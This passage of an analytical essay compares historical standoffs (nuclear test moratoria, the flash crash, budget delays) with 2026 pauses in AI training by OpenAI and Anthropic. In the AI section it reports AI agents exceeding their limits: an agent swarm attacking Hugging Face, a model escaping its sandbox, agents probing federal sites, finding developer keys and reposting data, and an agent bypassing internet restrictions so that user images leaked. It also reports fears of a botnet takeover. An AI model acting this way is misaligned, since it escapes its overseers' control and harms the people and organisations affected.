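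Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, tested what ends the delay, using yearly data from many countries between 1960 and 2003. They counted a year as a crisis if the deficit was at least 4.75 percent of national income or inflation was at least 14.05 percent, the cutoffs for the worst 25 percent of the sample. They then measured how much the deficit or inflation fell over the next one to four years.

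Crises led to larger deficit corrections. In the year after a crisis, the deficit fell by about 1.5 percent of national income in countries without a directly elected president and by about 3.4 percent in countries with one. The correction was also larger where the executive faced fewer constraints. Alesina and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a crisis ends the delay sooner when one side can override the other.

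Part of the effect of crises may be a statistical accident, because an unusually large deficit tends to shrink the following year even if nobody changes policy. Comparing political systems is more informative, because the deficit was unusually large in both groups. But presidential systems may differ from parliamentary ones in ways the data don't measure.

New governments made a smaller difference. Each additional year before the next election was associated with an extra deficit cut of about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of national income, with no similar effect on inflation. A war of attrition could explain the timing, because an election reveals which side is stronger and so gives both sides a reason to wait for it. Governments might also avoid raising taxes just before an election, and Alesina and colleagues say it is difficult to tell these explanations apart.

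Outside help had at best a weak effect. A loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) might end the delay by imposing conditions, or prolong it by making the deficit easier to live with. Countries seek loans because they are in trouble, so it is hard to separate the effect of the loan from the effect of the trouble.

The same problem appears when a society adapts to the damage. Alesina and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Hamann and Prati, who found that countries with high inflation did not become more likely to end it over time. This may be because wages and contracts in these countries rose automatically with prices, which made inflation less painful.

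### Three attempts to stop nuclear tests

Nuclear tests in the open air spread radioactive fallout across borders, so the countries running them endangered each other's people and everyone else's. A country that stopped testing would prevent only its own fallout, and it risked falling behind in weapons design. That risk gave each country a reason to want its rival to stop first.

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a series of tests. The United States and Britain were about to begin theirs and went ahead. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva.

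All three countries then hurried to test before the talks. The United States set off 37 devices in Nevada between mid-September and 30 October. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September and continued until 3 November, a few days after the talks began. The United States carried out 77 tests that year, more than twice as many as in 1957.

The deadline calculations for the running example assume that the danger before the date is fixed, but in 1958 the approaching date increased it. In the example, a joint halt three months away lowers the chance of disaster from 4.8 to 3.0 percent. If a last-minute rush raised the hazard rate by half, the chance would fall only to 4.4 percent.

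The pause that followed lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union ended it on 1 September 1961, and the United States resumed underground testing two weeks later. In 1962 the two countries carried out a total of 175 tests, far more than in any year before the pause. A treaty in 1963 ended their tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but still allowed underground tests.

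The later pauses therefore had much less to do with fallout. On 6 August 1985, the Soviet Union stopped all its tests and invited the United States to do the same. It extended the pause several times, but the United States carried out more than 20 tests during the pause. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987.

Slow detection doesn't explain why the United States kept testing after the Soviet Union stopped. American scientists from a private environmental group set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in 1986, with Soviet permission. The US government said it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and could not adequately verify a permanent ban. If it preferred to keep testing whatever the Soviet Union did, the two countries were not in a war of attrition, and the Soviet Union could not have won by waiting longer or by stopping first.

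The Soviet Union made a similar offer in October 1991, and this time three other nuclear powers stopped testing too. Kazakhstan had closed the main Soviet test site that August, after years of public protest, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev then announced a one-year pause. France suspended its tests in April 1992. The US Congress then passed a nine-month pause, which President George H. W. Bush signed into law on 2 October. Britain had to stop as well because it used the American site in Nevada.

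The Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, which removed much of the reason for the rivalry and much of the prize for outlasting the other side. One halt may therefore not have led to the next, even though the order of events suggests it did. Meanwhile, China kept testing until 1996, and France carried out another series in 1995 and 1996, before both signed a comprehensive test ban.

### A five-second pause in automated trading

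On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in what is now called the flash crash. Staff from two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated it, and their final findings are dated 30 September 2010 on the CFTC's *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS* page.

The trade publication FOW summarised the findings in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. A fund manager's algorithm sold about 35,000 E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, between 2:32 and 2:45 pm, when there were too few buyers to absorb the selling. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software automatically stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, selling pressure had eased, more traders were interested in buying, and prices began to recover.

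This case is a useful example of an outside trigger that stops everyone at once, so no trader had to go first or trust the others to follow. It isn't a war of attrition, because nobody was trying to outlast a rival for a prize. The fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, while prices rose.

The evidence that the pause caused the recovery is limited, because nobody can observe the same crash without the pause. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with giving buyers time to return, but it had an interest in saying so. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

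The pause also covered only one market. A second shortage of buyers, for individual shares, began at about the moment it took effect. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June the SEC approved rules that stop trading in a share on every US exchange for five minutes if its price moves 10 percent within five minutes. A trigger that stopped only some AI developers would leave a similar gap.

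### How the cases compare

The table compares the cases. For nuclear testing, the delay runs from the first Soviet announcement to the American halt, or to the Soviet resumption in 1987.

| Case | Delay | Who gave way first | What ended it | Who bore the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinemas | 2.7 years, including about 5 weeks at a loss | The owner with most to gain from leaving, by assumption | Growing losses | Each owner |
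| Oil leases | Up to 5 years | Owners of the most promising tracts | A neighbour's result or the expiry date | Each owner |
| Wage strikes | Half under 11 days | Usually the side with higher waiting costs | Surrender by one side | Each side separately |
| Public budgets | Often years | The weaker group, in theory | Crises, especially under strong governments | Everyone in the country |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | 7 months | The Soviet Union, which then resumed | An announced date for both | Everyone |
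| Nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Almost 19 months | The Soviet Union alone | The Soviet Union resumed | Mostly the two rivals |
| Nuclear tests, 1991–92 | About a year | The Soviet Union | Domestic politics and the end of the Cold War | Mostly the two rivals |
| Flash crash | Minutes | Nobody | An automatic pause | Everyone in the market |

The best evidence on who gives way comes from the strikes, where researchers could measure how the two sides' costs differed. But strikes differ from the cases with a shared danger, because a striker who gave in was safe from further losses. In the shared-danger cases, the evidence is mostly about what ended the delay, and an outside event or a fixed date mattered more than either side's endurance.

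The oil leases and the 1958 tests also suggest that deadlines affect behaviour in the field at least as strongly as in the laboratory. People rushed to do what the deadline would soon prevent. Oil companies drilled before they lost their leases, and the nuclear powers tested before they had to stop. If a government announced that AI training must stop in six months, developers might likewise use the time to train as much as they could.

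### The standoffs that are missing

All these records leave out some standoffs in which one side gave way at once, because there is often nothing to record. A company that expects to lose a strike may raise wages to avoid it, and a cinema owner may never open next to a stronger rival.

This can reverse which developer appears to yield. In the earlier example with committed types, the cautious developer halts immediately about 97 percent of the time, but in the few standoffs that continue, the careless one halts four times as fast. A researcher who saw only those standoffs would conclude that the careless developer usually yields, although the cautious one yields in more than 97 percent of all cases.

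The studies deal with part of this problem. Takahashi models which cinemas would have opened in the first place. Hendricks and Porter follow every lease in their sample from its sale, even if nobody drilled it, but they can't include the many tracts that received no bids. Geraghty and Wiseman could measure the disputed wage only when workers won a raise or failed to stop a cut, so they dropped almost half of the wage strikes and gave the rest different weights. They also cite a check against newspapers in Terre Haute, Indiana, which found that the official reports missed half of the city's strikes.

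A harder problem is that none of the cases includes a standoff that ended in a shared disaster. In the running example, one standoff in 21 ends in disaster. If those disasters left no record, the remaining 20 in every 21 would make waiting look perfectly safe. Records of smaller disasters might survive, but a disaster large enough to destroy both sides could also destroy the evidence and the people who would study it.

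The missing disasters would also make standoffs look shorter if the rivals' fears were private. In the earlier example with hidden disaster losses, only about 2 percent of the standoffs that end in the first few days end in disaster, compared with 20 percent of those that end after 45 months. The record would therefore lose a larger share of the long standoffs, in which the rivals least worried about disaster are still waiting. Near misses, such as those in the Cuban missile crisis, can fill part of the gap, but only if someone noticed them and later made them public.

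## What AI developers and governments have said and done

During 2026 the heads of the leading AI developers often said they would slow down or stop, usually if certain conditions were met. Their companies also halted some of their work, which is better evidence of what they would give up. A developer can develop new models more slowly, withhold a finished model, or switch off a model that customers already use. It can do any one of these without the others, so a "pause" in a headline may leave most of a company's systems running.

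### Promises that depend on rivals

Several developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, and must announce the adjustment publicly. The clause means OpenAI need not be the only cautious company, but also that one rival's careless release could lead OpenAI to weaken its own safeguards.

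In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favoured a pause if every competitor joined it, Hashim and Ford reported in *Transformer*. A month later, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A company in a war of attrition might do this because a promise to halt weakens its position, but Anthropic might also have thought that halting alone made nobody safer.

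In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI systems might design their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2026) reported that the company supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic conceded that pausing alone would be easier but thought it would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going.

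Anthropic's account describes either a coordination problem or a race that the company would have continued whatever its rivals did. It doesn't describe a war of attrition, because the danger would last until every developer stopped, and rivals would not follow a developer that halted alone.

By contrast, OpenAI said the same week that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Neither company offered to stop first.

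### The endorsements of 12 September

By September, Amodei had become convinced that the industry was moving too fast, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was OpenAI's disclosure in July that a swarm of its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

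The title is easy to misread. Pacing, Amodei wrote, does not mean halting model training or technical progress. It means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. His plan had three steps:

- Each leading developer gives evaluators lasting access like that of an employee.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
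- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else to do so. Evaluators can report what a company is doing, but their presence doesn't slow the company down.

Rivals responded to Amodei within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published at 10 am Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 pm, and at 7 pm Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

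Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma or a war of attrition would also rather slow down together than race until disaster, so this agreement does not prove that the companies face a coordination problem that signing a pact would solve. The endorsements are little evidence of what each company would do once a rival had slowed down and given it the chance to pull ahead.

That night, David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, their proposal was either an election-season stunt or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that a company helps to write and that protect it from competitors. Three days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). He too said that pacing is not the same as stopping.

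President Trump rejected a slowdown. After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in late September, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. But he and Xi had agreed to share information about the dangers of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) praises the White House for setting up an incident-reporting hotline with China. He also says the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence calls for steps similar to embedding evaluators across the industry. A hotline or an evaluator could help rivals learn of an accident or a halt sooner, but someone would still have to decide to halt.

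### What Anthropic and OpenAI slowed

OpenAI had already paused some training by the time Amodei published his first essay, and both companies slowed part of their work afterwards.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | When | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of frontier models | From July, with news reports on 18 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 25 September to about 23 October | Several security incidents |
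| Anthropic | The start of training for its next frontier model | From November to January at the earliest | No incident, according to Amodei |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in research on improving later models | 14 days per model | Concern about recursive self-improvement |

OpenAI's first pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. OpenAI stopped only some of its training, according to the headline of ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

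*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes the second pause. Hours before announcing the pause, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, they found developer keys to Department of Education data but gathered only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

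OpenAI resumed frontier AI training about four weeks after pausing it, once it had tightened security and barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report, adds that in one of the incidents an agent in training used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach public chatbot services, and users' images leaked. OpenAI said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

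Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier Claude model by at least six weeks, to give the company time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei said he would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

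Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month gap. But in his September essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two for safety research, and a single year would take almost nine such delays.

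A delay also postpones danger without necessarily removing it. If training the next model adds 1 percentage point to the monthly hazard rate, starting six weeks later puts off about 1.5 percentage points of risk. Total risk falls only if Anthropic uses those weeks to make the training safer. Outsiders can't easily check whether it does, or whether the training would have started in November anyway.

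The 14-day wait is a smaller step. If Anthropic finished a new frontier model every three months and did no research during each wait, the cycle would be about 15 percent longer. In practice the effect should be smaller, since researchers can keep using the previous model.

Neither company stopped offering its existing products. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month it had planned to start training the delayed model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models were also available by the end of November. Several of the summer's incidents involved internal or unreleased models, so pausing training removes some of the danger while the pause lasts, but it does not reduce the danger from models that customers are already using.

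### Whether rivals halted too

The reports on OpenAI's two pauses mention no rival that stopped in response. Anthropic's delay began after OpenAI had resumed, so the two companies' disclosed pauses did not overlap. OpenAI's competitors may have thought the problem was OpenAI's security rather than a danger they shared. But Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and Condon reports that several other developers had disclosed similar incidents.

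Four weeks is also a short time for rivals to respond to a halt. A company that wanted to join OpenAI's pause would have had to interrupt its own training, perhaps only days before OpenAI resumed. OpenAI had made resuming conditional on its own safeguards, so a rival could not have lengthened the pause by joining it.

Pauses this short resemble a repeated volunteer's dilemma more than a single war of attrition. OpenAI gave up some weeks of progress but stayed in the race, so its rivals gained some weeks rather than the full prize for outlasting it. The companies paused one after the other, but there's no sign that they agreed to take turns. OpenAI paused after its own incidents, and Amodei presented Anthropic's pause as a precaution.

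The dates give a rough idea of how long rivals might take to learn of a halt. Condon dates OpenAI's first pause to July, but public reports appeared on 18 August, at least 18 days later. Amodei disclosed Anthropic's delay at the end of the month in which training was due to start. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, lags this short give a developer more than a 90 percent chance that its rival will find out before a disaster. But OpenAI and Anthropic announced these halts themselves, so the dates don't show how long a rival would take to discover that a company had secretly resumed.

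### Halts that came from outside

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which customers were already using, according to an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, after 19 days. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of a new model, GPT-5.6.

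The June order applied only to Anthropic, just as the trading pause in the flash crash covered only one market, so it did nothing about the danger from other developers' systems. Stopping one company could still have removed much of the risk if the government had chosen Anthropic because its models were the most dangerous.

The latest case concerns research rather than a model. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards. Because the request reportedly went to both companies, the case tests the government's influence over them, but not whether either would stop and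 let the other continue.

Developers may already be responding to the prospect of a harsher order, which gives them a reason to halt voluntarily. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that public restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it had not chosen. In November, the Democrats won the midterm elections, which made new rules more likely, and both companies called for limits by the end of the month.

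The timing fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. Both of OpenAI's training pauses came before the election and soon after security incidents, which are a simpler explanation than fear of Congress.

### The argument that Chinese developers would not stop

Critics of a slowdown argue that Chinese companies would use it to catch up. Berkowitz saw no comparable change in attitude in China, and Amodei accepts part of the critics' argument. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead Chinese ones, because if they slow by more, projects that have not slowed will overtake them.

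The US lead may not be long enough to provide the extra year or two Amodei wanted. Unless China also slows down, a US slowdown can gain only as much time as the US lead allows. Amodei also supports export controls, which could lengthen the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

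The argument is strongest if the danger lasts until every developer stops, and weaker if each company's systems add their own danger. It is also much stronger against a permanent halt than against a six-week delay.

Switching off Chinese systems would be harder still. Many of the best open models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese start-ups. Even if their developers agreed to stop, copies would keep running elsewhere, including at US companies. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) says some US businesses use these models to save money and might revolt against restrictions on them.

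Nobody has tested the claim that China would refuse to pause. Trump and Xi agreed to share information, which is much less than offering each other a pause. Chinese developers could likewise argue that the United States would refuse, since Trump had publicly said that it would keep its lead and not slow down. A refusal by either side then gives the other a good reason to refuse as well.

### How well the explanations fit

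A war of attrition explains why companies that warn of disaster keep going and why they care so much about losing a few months. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down would put them at a competitive disadvantage. But a developer in a war of attrition keeps going because its rival might stop first, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gives nearly the opposite reason, which is that he thinks others would carry on without him. He also calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

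Companies don't usually announce that they are waiting for a competitor to halt first, so these statements can't rule out a war of attrition. Mowshowitz also disputes how much a developer would lose by falling behind. Amodei says that leading helps Anthropic persuade other companies to adopt its safety practices, but concedes that it can still persuade them to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's effort to lead also makes its rivals race harder. If he is right, Anthropic would lose less of its influence on safety by halting than Amodei suggests.

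The coordination explanation fits many of the proposals better. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits that developers would promise not to exceed until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common metric. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They argued that common standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

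These plans lack what a joint halt would need to work. Pachocki gave neither a first ceiling nor a date, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展“限速”，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026). He also conceded that perplexity scores are hard to compare across laboratories and miss much of what models gain by reasoning at length. Altman and Brockman did not explain who would enforce the limits. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get every frontier developer to agree on a method. Amodei says that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

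Companies have made more progress on verification. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and in mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic said in June that a pause would need a credible way to show that companies had slowed. Competitors must also trust the evaluators. Olson writes that sceptics object to METR, an evaluator that Anthropic has suggested, because of its financial and personal ties to the company.

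Critics who see a bid for favourable regulation, including Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley, argue that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Gavin Baker, another investor, thinks Amodei is sincere but that his proposals would also help Anthropic's business in the long run. The timing encouraged suspicion because Anthropic was about to file for a very large stock market listing. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had already told Scientific American in June that he did not think Anthropic really wanted to slow down.

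Some of Amodei's proposals don't fit this explanation well. He opposes letting a federal law block most stricter state laws, and he doesn't want compliance with new rules to protect companies from being sued. Both positions would expose Anthropic to more rules and lawsuits. But he also wants the law to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). That would hold back Anthropic's next models, but it would also make it harder for a less careful company to overtake Anthropic, so the proposal could benefit both safety and the company.

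Doubt about the danger may be a simpler explanation for why so little has stopped. To Vima reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that systems based on large language models will never rival human intelligence. Trump considers the fears overblown.

A developer that saw no danger in its system would keep running it whether or not it expected a rival to stop first. The developers' leaders don't hold that view, at least in public. But Amodei also believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". A developer that takes the danger seriously can still expect to lose more by stopping than by continuing carefully, and it too would keep running its system regardless of what it expected a rival to do.

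### Evidence that would separate them

The table shows what each explanation predicts a developer would do in situations that have not yet arisen.

| Situation | Waiting for a rival to give way | Willing to stop if others do | Seeking favourable rules | Expecting little danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival begins a long, verified pause | Keeps running | Joins it | Keeps running | Keeps running |
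| Trusted evaluators can confirm what every developer is doing | Changes little | Soon agrees to slow down | Changes little | Changes little |
| A government proposes a cap that would stop every leader's next model | Probably accepts | Accepts | Resists unless it shuts out competitors | Resists |
| Evaluators see the company's private risk estimates | High | High | High or low | Low |

The best test of the coordination explanation would be a pause by one company that lasted long enough for others to verify it and respond. OpenAI's pause in September was too short for that, so rivals that kept running their systems afterwards might have been competing or waiting for proof that OpenAI had paused.

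The level of Pachocki's ceiling would be better evidence of OpenAI's motives than the proposal itself. If the ceiling were well above every model now in development, OpenAI would give up nothing for some time. Accepting one below its own next model would mean giving up something valuable, and would make it harder to argue that OpenAI only wanted to restrain others.

A company that keeps going when a rival stops may be in a war of attrition, or it may believe the danger is small. Its private estimates of the danger are the most important evidence for telling which. Embedded evaluators might see these estimates, along with the reasons executives gave for delaying or continuing a training run. If internal records showed that a company expected a serious disaster but kept going in the hope that a competitor would stop first, they would be much stronger evidence of a war of attrition than anything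 its leaders have said in public.

It is not yet known how China would respond to a specific offer to pause. The United States could propose a pause of fixed length, with inspections on both sides and a right to resume if either side cheated. A refusal would support the critics, though it might also reflect distrust of the inspections, while an acceptance would show that at least one government had been wrong about the other.
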